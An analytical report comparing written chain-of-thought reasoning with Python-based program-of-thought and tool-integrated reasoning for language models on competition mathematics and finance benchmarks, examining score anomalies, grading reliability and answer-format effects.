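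DeepSeek-V3.1's FinanceMath exchanges averaged 598 tokens with the zero-shot prompt, while each of the other four models averaged 2,000 or more. Much of the 598 must have been the prompt itself. DeepSeek-V3.1 can run with or without its reasoning mode, and the researchers probably ran it without. If so, its scores are those of an ordinary chat model that writes short working, and only four of the five models were reasoning models.

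### Competition problems with short answers

Averages over a whole benchmark combine mathematics with physics, and problems that have an answer with problems that require a proof. The next table gives the five models' average on each part separately.

| Part | Problems | Zero-shot (%) | CoT (%) | PoT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-AnswerBench, mathematics answers | 400 | 49.7 | 49.8 | 40.8 |
| OlympiadBench, mathematics answers | 674 | 65.2 | 78.1 | 76.1 |
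| IMO-ProofBench, mathematics proofs | 60 | 36.4 | 34.2 | 31.5 |
| OlympiadBench, mathematics proofs | 503 | 20.8 | 23.7 | 16.6 |
| OlympiadBench, physics answers | 236 | 44.4 | 44.9 | 39.9 |
| OlympiadBench, physics proofs | 25 | 65.6 | 76.8 | 36.0 |

The results on the two mathematics benchmarks seem to disagree. The CoT instruction made no difference on IMO-AnswerBench but added 13 points on OlympiadBench. PoT was 9 points behind CoT on IMO-AnswerBench but only 2 behind on OlympiadBench. Each of these rows contains one strange result that distorts the comparison.

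On the OlympiadBench mathematics answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.9% with the zero-shot prompt, 83.2% with CoT and 86.1% with PoT. It answered 215 of the 674 problems correctly with the zero-shot prompt and 561 with CoT, and it is very unlikely that it could solve the extra 346 only when told to work in steps. Across OlympiadBench it used slightly more tokens with the zero-shot prompt (17,645) than with CoT (17,144), so it was not skipping its reasoning. On the harder IMO-AnswerBench problems, it scored 68.5% with the zero-shot prompt and 69.3% with CoT. On the OlympiadBench physics answers, which used the same templates, it did slightly better with the zero-shot prompt than with CoT. The most likely explanation is a technical fault in the zero-shot mathematics run, such as lost replies, replies cut off before the final answer, or answers that the extraction rule missed. The published scores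 don't show which of these happened, if any.

Without Gemini, the averages for the OlympiadBench mathematics answers are 73.5% for zero-shot, 76.9% for CoT and 73.6% for PoT, and the gain from the CoT instruction falls from 12.9 points to 3.3.

Qwen3-235B is the other model with strange scores. On IMO-AnswerBench it scored 7.8% with the zero-shot prompt, 8.8% with CoT and 15.5% with PoT, while Qwen3-30B, a much smaller model from the same family, scored 61.5%, 60.8% and 54.5%. Luong and colleagues measured 53.8% for a version of Qwen3-235B on the same 400 problems. Their scores for GPT-5 (65.6%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (68.2%) are within about two points of Nitarach and colleagues' zero-shot scores, so the marking seems to have worked for those models.

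The low Qwen3-235B score probably reflects a fault in how its replies were produced or marked. The replies were around 16,000 tokens long, and the same model scored 70.4% on the OlympiadBench mathematics answers. A limit on output length could have cut off many replies before the answer, or the marker could have failed to find answers in an unusual layout. At least one reply also seems to be missing from the physics results, since the model's score of 36.60% does not correspond to a whole number of problems out of 236 but matches 86 out of 235. Qwen3-235B is also the only model that did better with PoT than with CoT on IMO-AnswerBench, and shorter or easier-to-read replies would explain that as well as any benefit from Python.

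Excluding Qwen3-235B widens PoT's deficit on IMO-AnswerBench from 9 points to 13. Zero-shot and CoT then both average 60.1%, and PoT averages 47.1%. The drop from CoT to PoT was large for GPT-5 (67.8% to 49.5%) and DeepSeek-V3.1 (42.5% to 24.0%), and smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro (69.3% to 60.5%) and Qwen3-30B (60.8% to 54.5%).

On the OlympiadBench mathematics answers, the easier of the two competition sets, the effect of PoT depended on the model. Compared with CoT, it lowered accuracy by 8.0 points for GPT-5, 5.2 for Qwen3-235B and 4.5 for DeepSeek-V3.1, but raised it by 2.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8 for Qwen3-30B. On the harder set, PoT clearly lowered accuracy.

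### Proofs and physics

PoT is a poor fit for proofs. The OlympiadBench version of the prompt called for Python code and a "numerical answer" even when the problem was to prove a theorem. On the mathematics proofs, GPT-5's score dropped from 32.2% with CoT to 12.3% with PoT, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's dropped from 25.7% to 13.1%. Running a program would rarely help with such problems, and a language model graded the replies as proofs. The lower scores are best read as the effect of a prompt that called for the wrong kind of answer.

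Gemini 3 Pro marked all the IMO-ProofBench proofs and GPT-5.1 marked all the OlympiadBench proofs. The IMO-ProofBench percentages are consistent with shares of the available points, at seven per problem, rather than shares of problems solved. Luong and colleagues' human experts gave GPT-5's proofs 59.0% of the points on the easier half of this set and 20.0% on the harder half, or 39.5% overall. Nitarach and colleagues' automatic marker gave GPT-5 44.8% with the zero-shot prompt. For Qwen3-235B, the human figure was 19.3% and the automatic one 36.0%, though the two teams may have used different versions of the model. Lenient marking affects the comparison between formats less if it is equally lenient to each, but no one has checked that here.

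One physics problem shows how unreliable this marking can be. The task was to prove that, when one observer's coordinates are converted into another's, a certain rate of change is the same at every point in space and time, but the template required a final boxed answer. The reasoning in the zero-shot, CoT and PoT replies was sound, but all three ended with 0 in the box, and the marker rated them partly correct, largely because of the 0. The marker rated the F-1 reply correct. Nitarach and colleagues present this example as evidence that writing equations first prevented a conceptual error, but their published F-1 reply also ends with 0 in the box.

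The marker's judgment has a big effect on scores for the 25 physics proofs, where each problem is worth 4 points. PoT averaged 36.0% on these proofs, less than half the CoT average, which explains much of its poor result in the published OlympiadBench figure. On the 236 physics problems with answers, the two formats differed by 5 points.

### Finance scores, model by model

PoT's 9-point lead over CoT on FinanceMath comes from three of the five models. The published category scores and averages give these figures:

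| Model | Zero-shot (%) | CoT (%) | PoT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.0 | 42.5 | 54.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.5 | 56.0 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.5 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.5 | 35.0 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 27.5 | 28.0 | 37.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-30B each did equally well with CoT and PoT. PoT raised scores by 24.5 points for Qwen3-235B, 11.5 for GPT-5 and 9.5 for DeepSeek-V3.1. Apart from DeepSeek-V3.1, the models scored between 53.5% and 59.5% with PoT and between 35.0% and 56.0% with CoT. If differences in calculating ability caused the wide CoT range, one would expect Gemini and GPT-5 to score close together with CoT as well. More likely, the marking rejected some correct CoT answers because of how the models presented them.

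An earlier result supports this. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro with a CoT prompt on the same 200 problems, limiting replies to 512 tokens, and it scored 47.5%. GPT-5, a much stronger model that can reason at length, scored 42.5% in the 2026 study. GPT-5 is unlikely to be worse at college finance than Gemini 1.5 Pro was.

### The expected return on a share portfolio

The share-portfolio problem that every baseline prompt got wrong uses the Grinold–Kroner model, a formula that adds up the sources of return on a stock market. The inputs are a 2.4% return from dividends, 5.0% real earnings growth, 2.3% inflation, and a fall in the price-to-earnings ratio (the price investors pay for each dollar of earnings) from 14.5 to 14.0. The formula also has a term for changes in the number of shares, which is zero here.

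2.4% + 5.0% + 2.3% + (14.0 − 14.5) / 14.5 ≈ 9.7% − 3.448% ≈ 6.252%

The reference answer, 0.063, is the same return written as a fraction and rounded to three decimals. The baseline replies were in percent, and the PoT program's 6.252 was correct to three decimals, as the prompt required. Only the F-1 reply converted the inputs to fractions first and gave 0.063. The question has inputs in percent and no instruction to answer with a fraction, so 6.252 is a reasonable reply.

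Even a program that worked in fractions could have failed, because without rounding it would return 0.062517, which is 0.8% away from 0.063. That is outside both Nitarach and colleagues' tolerance of one part in a million and Tang and colleagues' 0.2%. The three-decimal rounding in the prompt is poorly suited to a tight tolerance when the numbers are small. It leaves only two significant digits in a return of 6%, so a reply matches the reference only if both are rounded the same way.

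The marking rule for FinanceMath is unclear. Nitarach and colleagues give the tolerance in one part of their appendix but "exact match" in a summary table. For their statistical tests, they count two answers as equal if they agree after rounding to three decimals. The answer 0.062517 fails the first two rules and passes the third, while 6.252 fails all three.

Problems whose answers can be written as either a percentage or a fraction could favor PoT. Zhao and colleagues had experts write every reference solution as a Python function that returns a number, and a program that stores 5% as 0.05 naturally returns a fraction. A text reply is more likely to end in a percentage. This difference would widen the gap between the formats even if their calculations were equally accurate, although the portfolio program worked in percent and failed. Zhao and colleagues estimated that mismatches in answer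 format caused about 2% errors in their own marking, but their prompt did not ask for three decimals. No one has counted how many of the 200 problems in the 2026 study were affected.

The nine risk-management problems may include several of the faulty items that Tang and colleagues found. Each of the four models with published category scores got two of the nine right with the zero-shot prompt and two with CoT.

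### Whether the PoT code ran

On the problems with answers, PoT was meant to produce code that the researchers ran. They also ran any code in F-1 replies. The details leave some doubt about how often this worked as intended.

The researchers describe the environment as having "standard libraries". The IMO-Bench prompt suggests NumPy and SymPy, which do not come with Python. If the environment had only the libraries that come with Python, every program that used either package would have crashed and been counted as wrong. The researchers more likely meant to include common scientific packages, but their wording is ambiguous.

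For many olympiad problems, the obvious program tests a huge number of cases, so some correct programs probably exceeded the 30-second limit, which did not apply to CoT replies.

The IMO-Bench PoT replies were supposed to contain both a program and a boxed answer. The model wrote the boxed answer before anyone ran the program, so that answer was a prediction of the program's output. A language model graded these replies by comparing the final answer with the reference, but the appendix does not state whether the grader was given the program's output or the boxed prediction. If it was given the prediction, the IMO-AnswerBench scores for PoT measure accuracy without code execution.

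The other prompts require replies to end with "So the final answer is" and a box, but the published PoT prompt for OlympiadBench does not. The extraction rule looks for a box and otherwise takes the last number in the reply, which in a reply full of code could be almost any number, such as one from an explanation. Running the code avoids this problem if the program prints only its result. The PoT reply to the physics proof did end that way, so the researchers may have left the instruction out of the published template by mistake.

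### A closer comparison with a shared opening

The researchers also ran a test that separates the formats more cleanly. They asked the models to write equations first in every condition, then added either no further instruction, a CoT instruction or a PoT instruction. They tested three of the models, all at their highest reasoning setting. The table shows accuracy on FinanceMath and on the OlympiadBench mathematics answers.

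| Model | Benchmark | Equations only (%) | With CoT (%) | With PoT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | FinanceMath | 63.0 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5 | OlympiadBench | 88.1 | 87.2 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | FinanceMath | 54.0 | 51.0 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | OlympiadBench | 81.5 | 81.3 | 79.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | FinanceMath | 60.5 | 60.0 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | OlympiadBench | 88.1 | 86.1 | 77.7 |

For GPT-5 and Qwen3-30B, no two formats were more than 3 points apart. GPT-5's 11.5-point gain from PoT on FinanceMath in the main test disappeared, which is consistent with its low CoT score in that test coming largely from the form of its answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost 19 points on FinanceMath and about 10 on OlympiadBench when it had to write code. The cause is unknown, but the large loss on FinanceMath suggests that many of its programs failed to run or returned answers in the wrong form.

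Most of the remaining errors came after the models had found the right equations. The researchers sampled 88 wrong F-1 replies from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and three other language models judged where each had gone wrong. In 73% of the 86 cases that all three judged, at least two judged that the equations were right and the mistake came later. All three agreed on only 60% of the cases, and the sample contained just 20 finance problems. A wrongly formatted answer would presumably count as a later mistake too, so this is only weak evidence that the models still struggle to calculate.

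The reasoning setting affected accuracy more than most changes of prompt. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 44.0% on FinanceMath with F-1 in the main test and 60.5% with equations only at its highest reasoning setting. On the OlympiadBench mathematics answers, its score rose from 72.1% to 88.1%. The two equation prompts differed slightly in wording, but this had almost no effect on GPT-5, which scored 64.0% on FinanceMath with F-1 and 63.0% with equations only.

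## Written reasoning and Python on competition mathematics

Nitarach and colleagues found that asking for Python lowered average scores on olympiad problems. Their averages do not show when code helps, because they combine problems that a short program can solve with problems that no program can solve. Some laboratories have tested the same model on the same contest with and without a Python interpreter. Other researchers have compared chain-of-thought and program-of-thought prompts on school and college problems.

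### Problems that suit code and problems that do not

How many positive integers *n* up to 2025 make *n*² + 1 divisible by 65? A written solution would normally use remainders. Since 65 = 5 × 13, *n*² + 1 must be divisible by both 5 and 13. It is divisible by 5 when *n* leaves remainder 2 or 3 modulo 5, and by 13 when *n* leaves remainder 5 or 8 modulo 13. Each of the four combinations gives exactly one remainder modulo 65, namely 8, 18, 47 or 57, so four of every 65 consecutive integers work.

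Since 2025 = 31 × 65 + 10, the 31 full runs give 124 numbers. Of the ten numbers left over, 2016 to 2025, only 2023 has one of the four remainders, so the answer is 125. Leaving out the incomplete run would give 124.

A program can skip the whole argument:

```python
print(sum((n*n + 1) % 65 == 0 for n in range(1, 2026)))
```

The loop tests all 2,025 numbers and prints 125. If the limit were 10¹⁸, it would run for thousands of years, while the remainder argument would be no longer.

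Programs that try every case are less useful in geometry. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, a 2025 study funded by the model's developer, xAI, describes a problem from HMMT, a school contest run by Harvard and MIT students. The task is to find the probability that the line through two random points inside a regular hexagon crosses a pair of opposite sides. A program could estimate the probability to a few decimals by sampling millions of pairs of points, but this would not give the exact value. Grok 4 solved the problem by writing out an integral over four variables. SymPy might evaluate such an integral, but the model would still have to set it up.

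Proofs gain even less from Python. One problem from the 2025 USAMO, the American olympiad, is to prove that a circle of cupcakes can be shared among a group so that everyone is satisfied, whatever their tastes, provided that each person could cut the circle into as many groups as there are people and be satisfied with any one of them. A program can check particular cases, but the proof must cover every number of cupcakes and people.

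Problem 15 of AIME 2025 is at the other extreme. The task is to count the triples of positive integers, each at most 3⁶ = 729, whose cubes add up to a multiple of 3⁷ = 2,187. When Epoch AI wrote its report, this was one of only 4 problems out of 105 in three contest benchmarks that no model had solved, yet it is easy to solve with a Python script. There are about 387 million triples, but a program that first counts how many cubes leave each remainder when divided by 2,187 needs to check only about half a million pairs.

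Epoch AI concluded that readers should disregard AIME and HMMT scores obtained with Python, because the setters wrote the problems to be solved by hand. That is good advice for ranking models by mathematical skill, but the scores are still useful for comparing formats because they show how much of a contest a script can do.

### Scores with and without Python

Recent models score so close to 100% on AIME that it leaves little room to measure differences between prompt formats. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) reports 97.7% for the language model Beam, 97.1% for Inkling and 99.2% for GLM 5.2 on the 30 problems of AIME 2026, so each missed less than one problem on average. Vals AI no longer adds new models to its *AIME* leaderboard because scores have saturated. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led it in April 2026 with 98.13%.

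Small models still have room to improve. Inspect Evals' *AIME 2026* (2026), part of a public collection of model tests, reports 76.7% for GPT-5-nano and 40.0% for GPT-5.4-nano. The test has only 30 problems, so the standard error of each score is 8 or 9 points, which is too large to detect a small effect of format in a single run.

Laboratories have started to use harder contest problems. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes Apex-Shortlist, a set of 48 problems on which the best models scored roughly 50% when researchers assembled it. In October, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reported that seven open models scored between 54.7% and 91.8% on this set without any tools, so the top scores on this newer set are approaching the maximum too.

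The direct comparisons date from 2025 and early 2026. The first four rows of the table come from *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The figures for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, come from *AgentMath* (2025).

| Model | Contest | Without Python (%) | With Python (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | HMMT 2025 | 93.7 | 94.7 |
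| Qwen3.5-122B | HMMT 2025 | 91.4 | 89.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | AIME 2025 | 89.1 | 99.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | AIME 2025 | 92.5 | 97.9 |
| o4-mini | AIME 2025 | 92.7 | 99.5 |

On AIME 2025, Python added 5 to 10 points, or one and a half to three problems out of 30. Problem 15 is worth 3.3 points, so it could account for a third of the gain or more. On HMMT, Python raised one model's score by about 1 point and lowered another's by about 2, both less than one problem out of 30. HMMT may contain fewer problems that a script can solve, or the newer models may need Python less. These scores can't separate the two explanations, because no model in the table took both contests.

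### The same question with more or less reasoning

OpenAI's gpt-oss models have three levels of reasoning effort. A user selects one with a phrase such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. OpenAI trained the models to write longer reasoning at the higher levels. Here too, a few words in the prompt change accuracy, as the table shows for AIME 2025.

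| Model | Python | Low (%) | Medium (%) | High (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | no | 50.4 | 80.0 | 92.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | yes | 72.9 | 91.6 | 97.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | no | 37.1 | 72.1 | 91.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | yes | 57.5 | 90.4 | 98.7 |

Without Python, moving from low to high effort raised the larger model's score by 42 points and the smaller model's by 55. Python added at most 22.5 points, and it helped less as the models reasoned more. The larger model gained 22.5 points from it at low effort, 11.6 at medium and 5.4 at high. Medium effort with Python (91.6%) almost matched high effort without it (92.5%), so an interpreter can replace a long written calculation to some extent. This may save many tokens, since the smaller model wrote more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per AIME problem on average.

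At high effort, the benefit of Python also depended on the year's problems. It added only 0.8 points to the larger model's score on AIME 2024, but 5.4 on AIME 2025. The exams are so short that one or two problems suited to a script can determine how useful code appears.

*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) independently tested gpt-oss on AIME 2025 and got quite different results. Over repeated runs, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, average scores were 59.8% at low effort, 68.9% at medium and 69.0% at high. Single runs at low effort ranged from 26.7% to 80.0%. Higher effort raises accuracy only if the test leaves room for the extra reasoning, so a limit on reply length could explain why high effort scored about the same as medium. The chat format is another possible cause, since OpenAI warned that the models need its own format to perform at their best.

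### Alternating between text and code

The models with Python access in these tests used tool-integrated reasoning instead of a PoT prompt. With this method, the model alternates between written reasoning and short pieces of code that an interpreter runs.

With a single PoT prompt, the model does not receive its program's output, so it cannot respond to a crash or an absurd result. In tool-integrated reasoning, the interpreter returns its output to the model, which can then correct errors in the code, test a guess on small cases, or switch from code to text. The gpt-oss models run Python in a notebook that keeps its variables between pieces of code, so later code can build on earlier code. The model writes the final answer itself, so answer extraction works as it does for CoT.

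On the divisibility problem with a limit of 10¹⁸, a model could run a loop over the first 65 numbers and find the solutions 8, 18, 47 and 57. It could then work out in text that the pattern repeats every 65 numbers, and use one more line of code for the final multiplication. A simple loop written in reply to a PoT prompt would take far too long to finish because it would check every number up to the limit.

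Python access alone does not make a weak model strong, as the small models trained for tool-integrated reasoning in 2025 show. *AgentMath* reports that ZeroTIR and SimpleTIR, both built on a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, scored 30.0% and 30.9% on AIME 2025 with Python. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, a model of the same size trained on long written solutions, scored 78.2% without it. Among models with 32 billion parameters, rStar2-Agent scored 57.3% with Python and Light-R1 scored 64.6% without it. The models' training data differed, so these are not controlled tests of Python, but training in long reasoning clearly made a larger difference than the interpreter did.

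Later developers combined written reasoning with Python. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super on the same competition problems both with and without a Python tool, and the model scored almost the same on HMMT with the tool as without it.

### CoT and PoT in four languages

A PoT prompt is still the usual test for models without an interactive interpreter. In *Does Math Reason the Same Across Languages?*, a paper at the 2026 Educational Data Mining conference, Colbus and Hosseini-Kivanani compared the three formats on Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They used GSM8K, SVAMP and CollegeMath, a set of college-level textbook problems. They translated the English problems into German, French and Luxembourgish with DeepL and spot-checked the results. The CoT and PoT scores in the table come from a majority vote over five replies, while the direct scores appear to come from single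 replies.

| Benchmark | Language | Direct answering (%) | CoT (%) | PoT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | English | 78.1 | 87.5 | 69.3 |
| GSM8K | German | 64.8 | 71.2 | 70.3 |
| GSM8K | French | 66.9 | 69.1 | 68.5 |
| GSM8K | Luxembourgish | 33.5 | 51.5 | 44.7 |
| SVAMP | English | 81.6 | 87.0 | 66.2 |
| SVAMP | German | 72.2 | 76.9 | 73.9 |
| SVAMP | French | 74.3 | 74.9 | 71.9 |
| SVAMP | Luxembourgish | 44.2 | 68.6 | 64.6 |
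| CollegeMath | English | 41.6 | 38.2 | 56.6 |
| CollegeMath | German | 41.0 | 40.0 | 48.7 |
| CollegeMath | French | 38.4 | 39.9 | 51.9 |
| CollegeMath | Luxembourgish | 31.1 | 35.6 | 42.1 |

PoT beat CoT on the college problems in all four languages, by 6.5 points in Luxembourgish and 18.4 in English. CoT beat PoT on the two sets of school problems in every language, though the gap was at most 3 points in German and French.

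The English school results look unreliable. PoT did worse in English than in German on both school sets, although the German problems were translations of the English ones. Colbus and Hosseini-Kivanani found that some programs contained invalid Python, lacked a print statement or calculated an intermediate quantity instead of the answer. Such faults should not be more common in English, so something in the English runs probably lowered their scores.

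Qwen3-32B's CoT score on GSM8K is also low. It got 87.5% with voting, while Sprague and colleagues had measured 87.9% for a much smaller and older Qwen model without voting. The paper attributes some CoT errors to incomplete extraction of the final answer. The direct scores also seem too high for replies without working, since the 14 models in Sprague and colleagues' tests averaged 32.1% on GSM8K. Qwen3-32B's built-in reasoning mode was probably on. The PoT lead on college problems is more trustworthy because it appears in every language and is large in most of them.

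### The same problems with different numbers

A model may have seen the GSM8K and MATH problems during training, which could inflate its score in any format. Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026), in *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, tested six models on original problems and on altered versions with the same solution method but different numbers. They used 1,121 original and 6,701 altered GSM8K problems, and 268 original and 1,513 altered MATH problems. An interpreter ran the PoT code. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on the original problems, then on the altered ones.

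| Model | GSM8K, CoT (%) | GSM8K, PoT (%) | MATH, CoT (%) | MATH, PoT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.9 → 72.5 | 88.9 → 75.7 | 84.8 → 52.5 | 81.9 → 59.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.9 → 44.6 | 57.6 → 49.2 | 32.9 → 20.5 | 31.3 → 24.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.0 → 81.1 | 97.0 → 83.5 | 99.9 → 71.5 | 94.4 → 70.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.7 → 69.0 | 70.0 → 55.9 | 89.8 → 45.2 | 47.5 → 36.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 97.3 → 72.6 | 94.6 → 80.1 | 99.9 → 71.8 | 93.7 → 64.3 |
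| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 97.0 → 73.8 | 96.8 → 77.0 | 99.6 → 67.6 | 96.3 → 66.5 |

On the original problems, CoT beat PoT for all six models on both benchmarks. On the altered GSM8K problems, PoT beat CoT for five of the six, by 7.5 points for gpt-oss-120b. Choosing a format from the original GSM8K results alone would have given those five models the less accurate format on the altered problems. On the altered MATH problems, CoT still beat PoT for the four stronger models, but PoT was ahead for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

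The drops in accuracy overstate the models' difficulty with new numbers. Zhou and colleagues estimate that about 8% of the altered GSM8K problems and 17% of the altered MATH problems have wrong reference answers, so a perfect model would score only about 92% and 83%. They report that removing those problems changed the drops only modestly. New numbers can also turn a whole-number answer into a fraction. If the calculation for a minimum number of books now gives 7.4, the program has to round up to 8. In the researchers' tests with Llama 3.1 8B, automatic rounding raised PoT accuracy on the altered GSM8K problems from 69.2% to 76.0%.

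Other settings may have hurt PoT. The researchers limited reasoning models to 2,048 tokens, a tenth of what gpt-oss-20b writes on a typical AIME problem. On the original MATH problems, Qwen3-8B scored 47.5% with PoT and 89.8% with CoT. The low PoT score seems to come more from missing or unfinished programs than from mathematical errors.

Zhou and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on Python solutions to GSM8K. The models became more consistent across versions of a problem, but partly because they now failed every version of problems they had previously solved in some versions. The gap between original and altered problems hardly narrowed, and the training did not reliably improve results when the prompt asked for chain-of-thought reasoning.

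They left AIME out because changing the numbers in a problem often changes which method works. For example, changing 65 to 63 in the divisibility problem lowers the answer from 125 to 0, because *n*² + 1 is never divisible by 3. A written solution then needs a new argument, while the program still works once the number is changed.

### Which problems gain from code

The strongest results on proofs do not depend on code. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had achieved gold-medal performance on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei, who said the model worked under the contestants' rules, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. A year later, a Chinese company's model earned full marks (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at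 maths Olympiad*).

Laboratories have improved proof scores by using more computation to write each proof. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a method that starts with 128 attempts at each proof, then checks and refines them. With this method, the model scored 35 of 42 points on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 41 of 42 on the 2026 USAMO.

For problems with a numerical answer, code helps most when the model can state the calculation exactly but would struggle to carry it out in text, such as a count over thousands of cases or a long college-level calculation. It helps least on proofs and on school problems with small numbers, where broken programs can cause more wrong answers than the code prevents by avoiding arithmetic errors. Longer reasoning reduces the benefit, at least on AIME. This breakdown by problem type rests partly on single examples, because the laboratories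 publish totals for whole contests. Scores for each problem, with and without Python, would show whether the gains on AIME 2025 came from a few questions like Problem 15 or from fewer slips throughout the exam.

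## Written reasoning and Python on financial calculation

Most financial problems need only addition, multiplication and powers, but the solver has to find the right figures, know which rule applies and carry out a long calculation to a set number of decimals. Python can do the long calculation, so PoT should do better here than on olympiad problems, and it did on FinQA in 2022 and FinanceMath in 2026. On six other finance benchmarks, PoT's effect ranges from a gain of more than 30 points for one model to a loss of more than 30 for another.

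### What a financial problem demands

An investor puts $120 million into a hedge fund, which earns 35% in a year. The fund charges a management fee of 2% of year-end assets and an incentive fee of 20% of any profit above a 5% hurdle, with profit calculated after the management fee. What is the investor's net return, in millions of dollars to two decimals?

The assets grow to $162 million, so the management fee is $3.24 million and $158.76 million remains. The hurdle is $126 million. The incentive fee is therefore 20% of 32.76, or $6.552 million, and the investor's profit is

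42 − 3.24 − 6.552 = 32.208, or $32.21 million.

A solver who forgets the hurdle charges the 20% on the whole remaining profit of $38.76 million and gets 31.01, and running that calculation in Python would give the same wrong answer. A solver who calculates correctly but answers 32,208,000 instead of using the requested unit would be marked wrong under a strict rule. Real questions are also harder because the figures often sit in a table with several years, several similar rows and a note that the amounts are in thousands. Python prevents arithmetic errors, but not errors in choosing the formula, figures or units.

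### FinanceReasoning

The hedge fund problem comes from FinanceReasoning, a benchmark of 2,238 problems by Tang and colleagues. They revised 1,330 problems from four public sets of finance problems. For each of the other 908, GPT-4o wrote a question and a Python solution based on a financial formula, and graduate students and two holders of the CFA, a professional investment qualification, checked the results. The formulas came from a library of 3,133 Python functions the team had extracted from the online encyclopedia Investopedia.

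The researchers tested 13 models, six of them reasoning models, with a CoT prompt and a PoT prompt, and executed the code the models wrote for the PoT prompt. An answer counted as correct if it was within 0.2% of the reference. They divided the problems into 1,000 Easy, 1,000 Medium and 238 Hard ones. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Hard, CoT (%) | Hard, PoT (%) | Easy, CoT (%) | Easy, PoT (%) |
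|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 81.1 | 89.1 | 88.0 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.2 | 85.3 | 89.8 | 89.2 |
| o3-mini | 77.3 | 84.0 | 88.8 | 88.1 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 63.5 | 61.8 | 83.5 | 74.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.5 | 83.6 | 87.7 | 88.4 |
| GPT-4o | 65.6 | 83.6 | 86.8 | 88.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.8 | 75.6 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.4 | 71.4 | 83.3 | 84.8 |

On the Hard problems, PoT beat CoT for 12 of the 13 models, and GPT-4o gained 18 points. Averaged over the 12 models with results on every test, PoT raised accuracy by 11.7 points on Hard and 1.1 on Medium but lowered it by 0.5 on Easy. The loss on Easy comes entirely from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, whose score fell by 8.6 points. No other model's score changed by more than 2.2 points on Easy.

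On the Hard set, PoT helped the seven ordinary chat models more than the six reasoning models, with average gains of 15.7 and 6.4 points. DeepSeek-R1 gained only 2.1 points, or five of the 238 problems. It wrote about 742,000 tokens with CoT and 743,000 with PoT, so asking for a program did not shorten its reasoning. GPT-4o wrote 173,000 tokens with CoT and 54,000 with PoT. With PoT, it matched DeepSeek-R1's CoT score using about a fourteenth as many tokens.

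### How the Hard problems became hard

Tang and colleagues did not ask people or models which problems were difficult. They calculated a difficulty score *rc* from each reference solution in Python:

*rc* = ln(max(*o*, 1)) + ln(max(*l* + *p*, 1)),

where *o* is the number of operators, *l* the number of lines of code and *p* the number of pairs of parentheses. The five-line program for the savings problem at the start of this report has five operators and three pairs of parentheses, so it scores ln 5 + ln 8 ≈ 3.7. The average is 1.69 for Easy problems, 3.00 for Medium and 4.88 for Hard. A typical Hard solution has about ten operators and an Easy one fewer than two.

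This rule rates problems with long arithmetic as Hard, and those are the problems where written reasoning is most prone to calculation errors that a Python interpreter avoids. A question about an obscure tax rule that needs one subtraction would count as Easy even if every model got it wrong. The Hard results are therefore good evidence that code helps with long calculations, but much weaker evidence that it helps with finance problems that are difficult for other reasons. The new problems may also favor long calculations, because GPT-4o wrote them around Python functions and the team prioritized functions with complex computation.

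### What DeepSeek-R1 got wrong

To find out where reasoning models fail, the researchers sorted 80 of DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers by cause.

| Cause | Easy (20) | Medium (20) | Hard (40) | All (80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation error | 9 | 8 | 15 | 32 |
| Wrong formula | 1 | 6 | 14 | 21 |
| Misunderstood problem | 7 | 5 | 8 | 20 |
| Wrong figure taken from the question | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

Tang and colleagues describe these as failures with PoT, but the table almost certainly describes written reasoning (CoT). Of the 80 failures, 32 are calculation errors, which is implausibly many if an interpreter did the arithmetic. DeepSeek-R1 scored 85.3% on Hard with PoT, which leaves 35 wrong answers, too few to supply a sample of 40. With CoT it scored 83.2%, which leaves exactly 40. The four sample replies in the appendix are also written solutions without code. If the table does describe written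 reasoning, an interpreter could have repaired at most two-fifths of these failures.

In one sample reply, DeepSeek-R1 priced a European put option, the right to sell a share at a fixed price on a fixed date. The standard formula subtracts one large amount from another, here about 49.90 − 44.44, so a small rounding error in either becomes a larger percentage error in the difference. DeepSeek-R1 rounded intermediate values and answered $5.44 instead of $5.46. This 0.37% error fails the 0.2% tolerance but would have passed BizBench's 1% tolerance.

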